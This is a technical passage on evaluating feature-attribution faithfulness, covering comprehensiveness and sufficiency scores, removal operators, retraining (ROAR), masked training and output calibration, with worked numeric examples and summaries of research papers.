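Suppose a model assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being positive and assigns empty text a probability of 0.50. Removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the review's tokens lowers the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, respectively. Keeping only those tokens lowers it by 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. These results give three different pairs of comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

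| Convention | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero bin is an empty rationale, divisor of six | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Zero bin counts as no change, divisor of six | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| No zero bin, divisor of five | 0.34 | 0.18 |

If every text has five distinct bins, the choice rescales or shifts every method's score equally, so it can't change which method ranks first on a given model and set of texts. But it makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

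In short texts, the first bins may contain the same rationale, since 1% and 5% of an 18-word sentence are both less than one word. The number of terms in the average then varies between sentences, because ferret counts repeated rationales only once. It also lists 0 as the best possible sufficiency score, although it allows scores down to −1 and treats lower scores as better. A score of −0.1 therefore counts as better than 0, but it is doubtful that this indicates a more faithful explanation, since the rationale has raised the model's confidence instead of reproducing it.

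To remove a word, ferret can either delete it or replace it with a mask token. Either way, the result may be unlike any text in the model's training data. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this to inflate both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

### Five bins or every depth

The alternative to bins is a full sweep, which removes features one at a time until none remain. This takes one model run per feature, so a 500-word review needs 500 runs instead of five.

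The two versions also emphasise different parts of the ranking. In a model that adds up its features' contributions, a token in the top 1% contributes to all five of ERASER's bins, while one ranked between 20% and 50% contributes only to the last. In a full sweep, the feature ranked j of N is removed at N − j + 1 of the N depths. The table shows the share of a token's contribution that reaches the final comprehensiveness score in a long text.

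| Place in the ranking | ERASER bins | Full sweep, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Below 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The bins are therefore much more sensitive than a full sweep to the top of the ranking. With the bins, a token just inside the top 1% counts two and a half times as much as one at 15%, while in a full sweep the two count almost equally. However, the order of tokens within each band doesn't affect the binned score, and neither does the order of the bottom half. A full sweep reflects the whole ranking, but at half of its depths the input has already lost most of its features.

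### The full sweep on the running example

In the running example, the output starts at 1.0, and removing a feature subtracts its weight. Method P removes A first, which lowers the output by 0.40, then B, which brings the total drop to 0.65. The table gives the total drop after each removal for the three methods. The average covers the five depths after depth zero, which we omit because its drop is always zero.

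| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, most important first | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Q, most important first | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| R, most important first | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| P, least important first | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Q, least important first | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
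| R, least important first | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The first three averages are the comprehensiveness scores, and the last three are the sufficiency scores. Removing the least important features first measures sufficiency because it leaves only the top four, then the top three, and finally nothing. P is best on both measures, followed by R and then Q. Random order averages 0.60 on both.

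Researchers call the two orders of removal "most relevant first" and "least relevant first". Some instead start from a blank input and add features one by one. A survey of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, points out that this is equivalent to removal. Adding the most important features first produces the same inputs as removing the least important first, in reverse order.

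The sufficiency of a ranking is therefore the comprehensiveness of the same ranking reversed. As *Normalized AOPC* (2024) notes, the best possible sufficiency score is the worst possible comprehensiveness score, and vice versa. In this example, every ranking scores between 0.43 and 0.77 on both measures. The correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.77, which may look mediocre because the scale seems to run to 1. Normalised AOPC rescales scores by the lowest and highest possible values.

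R ranks above Q here, as it does under RBO, but for a different reason. RBO penalises a swap by its position in the ranking, while AOPC penalises it by the difference in the features' effects. In this example, the penalty for swapping two neighbouring features is the difference between their weights divided by five. For R's swap of C and D, that is 0.10/5 = 0.02. If C and D had weights of 0.151 and 0.149, the penalty would be only 0.0004. AOPC therefore largely avoids the near-tie problem of top-k overlap.

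As with RBO, we can compare the scores with those of all 120 possible orders. Twenty-six of them have a comprehensiveness at least as high as Q's 0.69, and five score at least as high as R. Q's ranking scores above the average for a random order, but not unusually so.

DFKI lists several other ways to summarise the curves. One is to count how many features must be removed before the predicted class changes. Another is the area between the two curves, which equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency and is 0.34 for P, 0.18 for Q and 0.30 for R. Its main advantage is that random rankings average zero on any model, because a ranking and its reverse are equally likely.

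### Ties at a single depth, and soft erasure

If we remove only the top three features, P and Q both have a comprehensiveness of 0.85 because they share the same top three. R scores 0.75. Single-depth comprehensiveness therefore ranks Q above R, as top-3 overlap does, and can't detect that Q has A and C in the wrong order.

Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed soft erasure in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* to distinguish methods that pick the same top words but score them differently. In their example, two methods both pick "like" and "movie" as the top two words, so removing or keeping both words gives identical results despite the different scores. Soft erasure instead removes part of every word, in proportion to its score.

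The procedure works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Suppose a word's score is *a*, a number between 0 and 1.

- For soft sufficiency, each number in the word's embedding stays with probability a and otherwise becomes zero. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers.
- For soft comprehensiveness, each number stays with probability 1 − a, so the same word keeps about 20%.

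The model then runs once on the altered embeddings, and the measure is the drop in its score. This method doesn't require choosing k, and it uses every word's attribution score.

Zhao and Aletras also normalise the results. Let D be the drop when every embedding is zero. They treat negative drops as zero. For positive drops, their normalised comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness/D and their normalised sufficiency is 1 − sufficiency/D, so higher is better on both. The scores become unstable when D is small, as it is for a model that predicts the same class with nearly the same confidence from an empty input.

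We can apply soft erasure to the running example if we assume that removing part of a feature removes the same proportion of its weight. Suppose P's scores are the true weights, and Q's are the same except that A has 0.20 and C has 0.40. Soft comprehensiveness is then the sum of each feature's score times its true weight. It is 0.275 for P and 0.235 for Q, so they are no longer tied.

A full sweep also separates P from Q, since they differ at the first two depths. Unlike the sweep, soft erasure is sensitive to the sizes of the scores, which brings back the problem of units. Doubling all of P's scores would double its soft comprehensiveness to 0.55 without changing the relative importance of the words. If an explanation gave every word a score of 1, the comprehensiveness test would remove everything and the sufficiency test would remove nothing, so the explanation would get a perfect result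 on both measures despite containing no information. Comparisons between methods therefore need a common scale, such as scores that sum to the same total.

Zhao and Aletras tested soft erasure by its diagnosticity, which is how often a measure prefers a real attribution to random scores for the same text. They used five attribution methods and four datasets, with models from the BERT family. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. (The original measures in this comparison were normalised and averaged over ERASER's five bins.)

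The improvement is large, but the scores are still low. Without ties, a measure that chose at random would score 0.5. The original measures score well below that, and soft comprehensiveness scores only slightly above it. Ties may explain part of this, because diagnosticity counts them as failures, and treating negative drops as zero creates a tie whenever neither rationale lowers the model's score. Some of the attributions may also have been no better than random. Diagnosticity assumes that they were better, and the test can't check this.

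Some of the gain might also come from scale, because soft erasure favours a method whose scores are larger on average than the random ones, even if its ranking is poor. The results also varied a great deal by dataset. On news articles, soft comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.649, but soft sufficiency had only 0.294, worse than ordinary sufficiency at 0.385.

Zhao and Aletras found another reason not to rely on a single rationale length. As they lengthened the rationales, the normalised scores generally rose, but diagnosticity tended to fall. A long random rationale also contains much of the relevant text, so a good ranking is harder to distinguish from a random one. An evaluator who chose the length with the highest faithfulness scores would therefore tend to choose one where the scores were less informative.

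### When the two scores contain the same information

P beats Q by 0.08 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The margins match because the model is additive. Each feature's effect is the same whichever others are present, so either score determines the other.

Let c_k be the combined contribution of the top k features, and let D be the drop when all N are removed. Removing the top k lowers the score by c_k. Keeping only the top k removes everything else, which lowers the score by D − c_k. At any single depth, then,

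comprehensiveness + sufficiency = c_k + (D − c_k) = D.

In the full sweep, comprehensiveness averages c_k over k = 1 to N, while sufficiency averages D − c_k over k = 0 to N − 1. When we add the two averages, all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

D + (c_N − c_0)/N = D(1 + 1/N),

because c_N equals D and c_0 is zero. In the running example, D is 1 and N is 5, so the sum is 1.2 for every ranking: 0.77 + 0.43 for P, 0.69 + 0.51 for Q, and 0.75 + 0.45 for R. The extra 1/N comes from leaving out depth zero. If both averages include it and divide by N + 1, the sum is exactly D.

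The same argument applies to ERASER's bins. The sum depends on the convention for the zero bin, but not on the ranking. In an additive model, the method that is best on one measure is therefore also best on the other, so reporting both adds no information. The redundancy is even more obvious for the normalised scores of Zhao and Aletras, because in this case 1 − sufficiency/D equals comprehensiveness/D at any single depth.

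### Redundant and complementary features

The two measures give separate information only when features interact. Take a model with three features, each 0 or 1, and suppose that all three are 1 in the input we want to explain. Removing a feature sets it to 0. The first version of the model is

0.9 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.1 × x₃,

where the bracket equals 1 if at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The output is 1.0. If the rationale is {x₁}, removing it changes nothing, because x₂ can take its place, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 0.9, so sufficiency is 0.1. The rationale is nearly sufficient, but the model doesn't need it.

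The second version replaces "or" with "and", so the bracket equals 1 only if both features are 1. Removing x₁ now lowers the output to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.9. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 0, so sufficiency is 1.0, the worst possible.

The table adds two other rationales for comparison.

| Rationale | "Or": comprehensiveness | "Or": sufficiency | "And": comprehensiveness | "And": sufficiency |
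|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| {x₃} | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the "or" model, comprehensiveness favours {x₃} over {x₁}, although x₃ is worth only 0.1, while sufficiency strongly favours {x₁}. In the "and" model, both preferences are reversed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent.

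The conflict disappears for {x₁, x₂}, which scores 0.9 and 0.1 in both models. Once a rationale contains all the interacting features, the way they interact no longer affects its scores.

We can measure the interaction directly. For any model and any rationale r,

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = D + I,

where I = s(x) − s(r alone) − s(x without r) + s(nothing). I is the part of the full score that comes from having the rationale and the remaining features together. It is zero when the two parts simply add up, negative when each can replace the other, and positive when each needs the other. For {x₁}, it is −0.9 in the "or" model and 0.9 in the "and" model.

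Averaging over depths does not remove the conflict between the measures. The next table gives full-sweep scores for two rankings with the same first feature.

| Ranking | "Or": comprehensiveness | "Or": sufficiency | "And": comprehensiveness | "And": sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the "or" model, comprehensiveness is better when x₂ comes second, because the score falls only after both copies of the information are removed. Sufficiency is better when x₂ comes last, because a second copy adds nothing once x₁ is present. No ranking is best on both measures. The first ranking suits someone who wants to know everything the model could have used, and the second suits someone who wants the shortest adequate reason.

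### ERASER's results in 2020

DeYoung and colleagues used the averaged measures to compare attention, gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, with random scores as a reference. Most of the models combined BERT, a language model from 2018, with a small recurrent network, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how the measures behave on real text. The table gives the results for two of the datasets, Movies, a set of film reviews, and e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

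| Method | Movies: comprehensiveness | Movies: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME was best on both measures here and on six of the seven datasets overall. The exception was Evidence Inference, a set of reports on medical trials, where gradients were best on both. LIME probably has an advantage because the test, like LIME, works by removing words.

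On e-SNLI, attention had higher comprehensiveness than random order but worse sufficiency, meaning that keeping the words with the most attention preserved less of the model's confidence than keeping random words. On the fact-checking dataset, FEVER, attention and random order scored almost the same, with comprehensiveness of 0.037 and 0.034 and identical sufficiency of 0.122. Without the random scores, a reader could mistake 0.122 for a good result, since it is close to attention's 0.097 on Movies, where random order scored 0.330.

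The random scores also helped identify uninformative comparisons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about long passages, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was only 0.471. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.000 for random order to 0.028 for LIME, so the measure barely distinguished the methods. DeYoung and colleagues observe that models that performed poorly on their task tended to show only marginal differences from random.

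If the classifiers were additive, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would have the same sum for every method on a dataset. On Movies, the sum is 0.226 for attention, 0.254 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.388 for random order. On e-SNLI, the sums are 0.688, 0.652, 0.826 and 0.568, in the same order. The words clearly interact, so on these datasets reporting both measures gives more information than reporting one.

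The direction of the difference also fits the two toy models. On Movies, the sums for the real methods are lower than for random order, as in the "or" model. Reviewers usually express their verdict several times, so a few strong words can be sufficient for the prediction without being necessary. On e-SNLI, the sums are higher than for random order, as in the "and" model, perhaps because the classifier has to compare words from both sentences. This explanation is tentative, since the classifier's response to badly damaged sentences could produce similar sums.

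DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores matched the words that people had marked. Attention matched them better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, including Movies, but its comprehensiveness was lower than LIME's on all seven. The two measures therefore ranked the methods in opposite orders on those five datasets.

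## What happens to the model when features are removed

In the running example, removing a feature only subtracts its weight from the output. The effect is less predictable in a neural network, which is usually trained on complete texts or images. Such training data don't determine how the network should respond to a review with half the words masked, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rely on the model's scores for such inputs.

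### The out-of-distribution objection

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, develop the concern about out-of-distribution inputs into an objection to removal tests. It has three steps:

1. Removing features produces inputs unlike the model's training data.
2. The model's score for such an input reflects its strangeness as well as the missing information.
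3. A drop in the score therefore need not measure how important the removed features were.

Removing features can greatly reduce a model's accuracy because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

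Unfamiliar inputs can also push a model towards a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision model correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible, the model's answer changes to "healthy". Comprehensiveness would give those irrelevant regions a high score. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes a similar problem for sufficiency. The parts of toxic molecules that explanations pick out look more like non-toxic molecules to the classifier, so it labels them non-toxic. The poor sufficiency score could come from a bad explanation or from a classifier that was not trained on fragments.

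The objection applies more strongly to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness because sufficiency removes more of the text. With ERASER's bins, comprehensiveness removes at most half of a text, while sufficiency removes between half and 99%. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same asymmetry in images. They compared deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, with insertion, which adds them first to a blank image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

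The responses to the objection target different steps.

| Step | Response |
|---|---|
| Removal produces strange inputs | Train a model on altered inputs, or replace features with realistic ones |
| Strangeness affects the score | Correct the model's output on altered inputs |
| The drop need not measure importance | Argue that the response to a strange input is still the model's behaviour |

### Removal operators

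A removal operator is the rule for making a feature absent. There are five common kinds.

- Deletion takes a word out and closes the gap, so the text becomes shorter.
- A mask token marks the gap. BERT learns such a token in its first stage of training, but GPT-2 has none, so *Normalized AOPC* used GPT-2's end-of-sequence token instead.
- A fixed value, such as zero or the average over the dataset, replaces a pixel, a table entry or a word's embedding.
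- Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but stops the model from attending to the removed words.
- Sampling draws a replacement from the data or from a generative model.

The choice of removal operator can change which explanation scores higher, even when the model gives sensible outputs for every input. Suppose feature A in the running example is present in 90% of all inputs, and B, C, D and E are each present in 10%. Replacing A with its average lowers the output by only 0.04, while replacing B, C, D or E with its average lowers it by 0.225, 0.18, 0.09 or 0.045, respectively. The table gives full-sweep comprehensiveness for the same input under both operators.

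| Ranking | Replace with zero | Replace with average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.770 | 0.373 |
| R | 0.750 | 0.355 |
| Q | 0.690 | 0.429 |

Q goes from last to first because it ranks A third. The two operators compare the input with different alternatives, as two baselines for integrated gradients do, so neither result is a mistake.

Sampling A independently of the other features would give the same expected result as using the average, because this model is additive. A sampler that accounts for the remaining features could give a different result. For example, if B never occurs without A, the sampler always restores A while B is present, so removing A has no effect.

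Picard and colleagues show that the problem applies to linear models in general. Replacing features with zero favours gradients times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method that averages over random masks). Adding random noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. For example, one feature might have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, and another a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 0.5, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.3, so the first matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to the second changes the output three times as much as adding it to the first, because the effect depends only on the weight.

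They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 replacement rules, and how the methods ranked on deletion depended heavily on the rule. Among the standard rules, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. To improve on this trade-off, they generated for each network an image that produces almost no activity in its second-to-last layer, and used it as the replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and evaluates every method with two removal operators.

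In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same random words from text in five ways and compared how each affected the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Using the mask token or attention masking reduced accuracy the least. On sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with the mask token. Sampling replacement words from a language model and averaging the predictions often gave accuracy more than ten points below that of the best method.

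Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the model. This proxy is doubtful when sampled words replace the removed ones, because a natural replacement can be evidence for the wrong class.

### Operators in an autoregressive model

The best operator for BERT can be among the worst for an autoregressive model, which learns by predicting the next word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of unaltered sentences would also count. The table shows the percentage of altered film-review sentences that were out-of-distribution for the general-purpose version of Gemma, for each attribution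 method used to choose the words to remove. The last three rows use editors, separate language models that fill the gaps with plausible words.

| Operator | Gradient size | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Attention masking | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Editor, Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
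| Editor, Pythia 2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Editor, GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

The deletion row is the most troubling for comparisons between methods. Deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest produced strange text about four times as often as deleting the words with the largest gradients. One method could therefore get a higher comprehensiveness score than another just because its deletions leave sentences that are less natural.

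*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) recommends comparing every score with that of a random attribution, as Samek and colleagues did for images. This comparison can't correct for damage from removing features if that damage differs between attribution methods.

When Gemma was fine-tuned on the classification task, at most 2.3% of these sentences failed the test under any operator. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes the model resilient to corrupted text. Fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at estimating how probable a text is, in which case the test would miss strange inputs. But the attribution methods ranked similarly under all seven operators for the fine-tuned model, which supports their conclusion. For the general-purpose model, only the three editors gave similar rankings.

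### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a benchmark that trains new models on altered images so that the altered test images resemble the training data. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with each attribution method, then replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. For each method and level, they trained networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured accuracy on the altered test images. The best method is the one that lowers accuracy most, since retraining can't recover removed information.

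Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided back-propagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level and on all three image collections, although they had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over such copies.

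The main drawback of retraining is the amount of computation it requires. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods, at five levels of removal with three runs each. This still took 120 runs, so the comparison used the small images of CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet.

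### What ROAR measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network is a different model from the one the attributions explain. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating how well a method finds the dataset's key features, whereas AOPC evaluates a particular model.

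Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data shows why retraining matters. All 16 features in their data contain noise from a shared source, but only four contain the signal that determines the label. They fitted a least-squares model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that, without retraining, the test wrongly gives the worst ranking a good score.

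Alternatively, a least-squares model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model then depends on those 12 features, so its accuracy should fall when they are removed. ROAR correctly shows that the task can be done without them, but this is a fact about the data, not the original model. The result without retraining may describe that model more faithfully.

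An attribution map can get a better ROAR score after losing information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied two filters to attribution maps. The filters use neither the image nor the model, so they can't add information about how the model works. Blurring the maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each value with the highest one nearby improved it in 74.

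The likely reason is that ROAR gives a method a better score when the pixels it removes form a compact shape. On photographs of birds, the retrained model's accuracy was 71% after removing random pixels that covered half the image, but only 28% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice of pixels depends on the model. This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

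Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining can also leak the correct label. An explanation is for a particular class, so the pattern of removed features may reveal that class to the retrained model.

### The case for testing the model as it is

Hase and colleagues reject part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence drops, there is "no ambiguity" about the cause, because replacing some features changed that model's output. A model that was familiar with the altered input would be a different model, trained on different data.

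This is correct, and it is enough for some purposes. For example, someone whose system will receive incomplete forms needs to know how the system responds to them, however unusual they are.

Testing only on realistic inputs can also make a feature look important when the model ignores it. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and the model uses only x₁. If we keep only x₂, a sampler that follows the data will restore x₁ and the output won't change. The rationale {x₂} then has a sufficiency of 0, the ideal score, although the model ignores x₂. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports the same weakness in Shapley values, which are highly sensitive to correlation when absent features are sampled from their distribution given the present ones.

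However, even when we know what caused a drop, it may not measure importance in the sense people expect. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurs in the training data for this task, so the model's score for that token depends largely on its earlier training and on chance.

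Suppose two such models both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.30. The comprehensiveness of "good" is then 0.05 for the first and 0.65 for the second, even if the models agree on every real word. Most people would expect the importance of "good" to depend on what the models learned about words. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that don't mean what people take them to mean.

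The same gap makes it possible to manipulate explanations deliberately. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an earlier demonstration in which researchers controlled a model's Shapley explanations by changing the model only on unrealistic inputs. Such cases are a strong reason to prefer realistic inputs, as in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). Testing the model as it is shows how it responds to a particular removal operator, but a claim about what it relies on in ordinary use needs further evidence.

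### Training with masked inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well, then explain and deploy that same model. Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, keeping the original labels. This counterfactual training, as they call it, lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

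Training on altered texts also changed which explanation method did best. Anchors is a method that looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. On SNLI, which has the same task as e-SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency for models trained on altered texts (0.31 against 0.27).

Comprehensiveness also fell for nearly every method, which Hase and colleagues take as evidence that strange inputs had inflated the earlier scores. *Normalized AOPC* lists their study among those that compare scores across models whose scores have different attainable limits, so the fall alone is weak evidence. The reversal between LIME and Anchors is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing methods within each model, though the two kinds of model may also work differently.

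Madsen and colleagues developed a more flexible version for RoBERTa. In each training batch, they left half the texts complete and masked words in the rest at random rates from 0% to 100%. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, but training needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. When every word was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models did about as well as that guess.

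Training on random masks doesn't guarantee that every masked text in an evaluation will resemble the training texts, because the evaluation masks the words that an explanation ranks highest rather than random ones. Madsen and colleagues added a statistical check for this, called MaSF. It records the usual range of the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then tests whether the values for the evaluation texts are unusual. Only models trained with masking passed consistently, apart from failures on a few datasets when every word was masked. Passing shows only that the test found no significant difference, but most evaluations don't include such a check.

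They then masked 10% of the words at a time, recomputing the explanation after each step. Their faithfulness score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, so a score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random. The table shows percentages for film-review sentences, with the words ranked by signed value and by absolute value.

| Method | Signed | Absolute |
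|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradients times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Occlusion has the same advantage here as LIME had on ERASER. The sign of an attribution matters as much as the attribution method, because ranking words by absolute value also masks words that count against the prediction. A search over masking orders reached a faithfulness score of 56.4, but it was designed to maximise that score.

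Masked training is probably the best option for someone who is building a classifier and can choose how to train it. It can't help with a model already in use, because a retrained model may rely on different words. The version for RoBERTa also needs a mask token, which many current language models lack.

### Counterfactual replacements

Replacing features with realistic content avoids retraining the model, but the replacement may restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good explanation ranks the snow first, but when an image generator replaces the removed snow with more snow, the classifier's score stays the same and the correct explanation fails the test.

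Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid this by giving the editor a target label, the model's second most likely one. They mask the top 10% of the words, and the editor fills the gaps with words that fit that label. If the model's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest masked words on average to change the prediction.

With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned Gemma, the average for film-review sentences was 33.5% for gradient size, 35.5% for occlusion, 44.1% for KernelSHAP, 45.7% for integrated gradients and 44.6% for randomly chosen words. For the general-purpose Gemma on news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

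Integrated gradients may still be useful despite these results. The study approximated the path from baseline to input with only five steps, and a finer approximation might do better. The study also counted sentences whose prediction never changed as 50%, which compresses the differences between methods.

The test's score depends not only on which words mattered, but also on where new evidence could go and how skilled the editor is. For example, an editor may be able to reverse a review by writing "awful" in place of a word that hardly affected the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model, and that generating replacements takes a lot of computation for long texts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) keeps soft erasure instead and adjusts for the amount of information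 that each method's scores would remove.

### Calibrating the output

The remedy that takes the least effort leaves the model and the strange inputs unchanged and corrects the model's output. Sridhar and colleagues start from missingness bias, the systematic shift in a model's predictions when features are absent. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and altered inputs. The bias is zero if the proportions are the same.

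Their method, MCal, works on the logits, which are the model's raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. If z is the list of logits, the corrected list is

z′ = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Suppose blacking out part of a scan always raises the logit for "healthy" by 2. The correction can then subtract 2 from that logit. To find W and b, MCal takes pairs of complete and altered inputs and fits the corrected prediction on the altered input to the original prediction on the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, so standard optimisation converges to the best linear correction. In a test of how MCal trains, every run took five seconds or less.

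On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal with a separate correction for each removal rate often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. With a single correction for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining.

The measure of bias is also rather weak, because a model that assigned classes at random in the right proportions would have no missingness bias, although its predictions would be worthless. Sridhar and colleagues also report more direct evidence from brain scans, where LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model had better sufficiency than those of the original. But we should expect some improvement, because MCal trains the correction to reproduce the full-input prediction from partial inputs.

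MCal may also change comparisons between explanations less than it changes their scores. In a two-class model with a single logit, a correction that preserves the order of the logits can't change which of two explanations does better on one input at one depth. It can change which does better only after averaging over inputs or depths.

The method needs access to the logits, which some commercial language models don't provide. It also becomes harder to fit as the number of classes grows. With m classes, W and b contain m² + m numbers, which is six for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler correction for such cases, with one weight and one constant per class.

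## How the model itself moves the faithfulness score

In the running example, a perfectly correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of only 0.77, and no ranking can do better. That maximum depends on the model's weights, so it differs between models. When two explanations come from different models, the one with the higher AOPC may be better, or its model may just make high scores easier to reach.

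### Correct attributions with unequal scores

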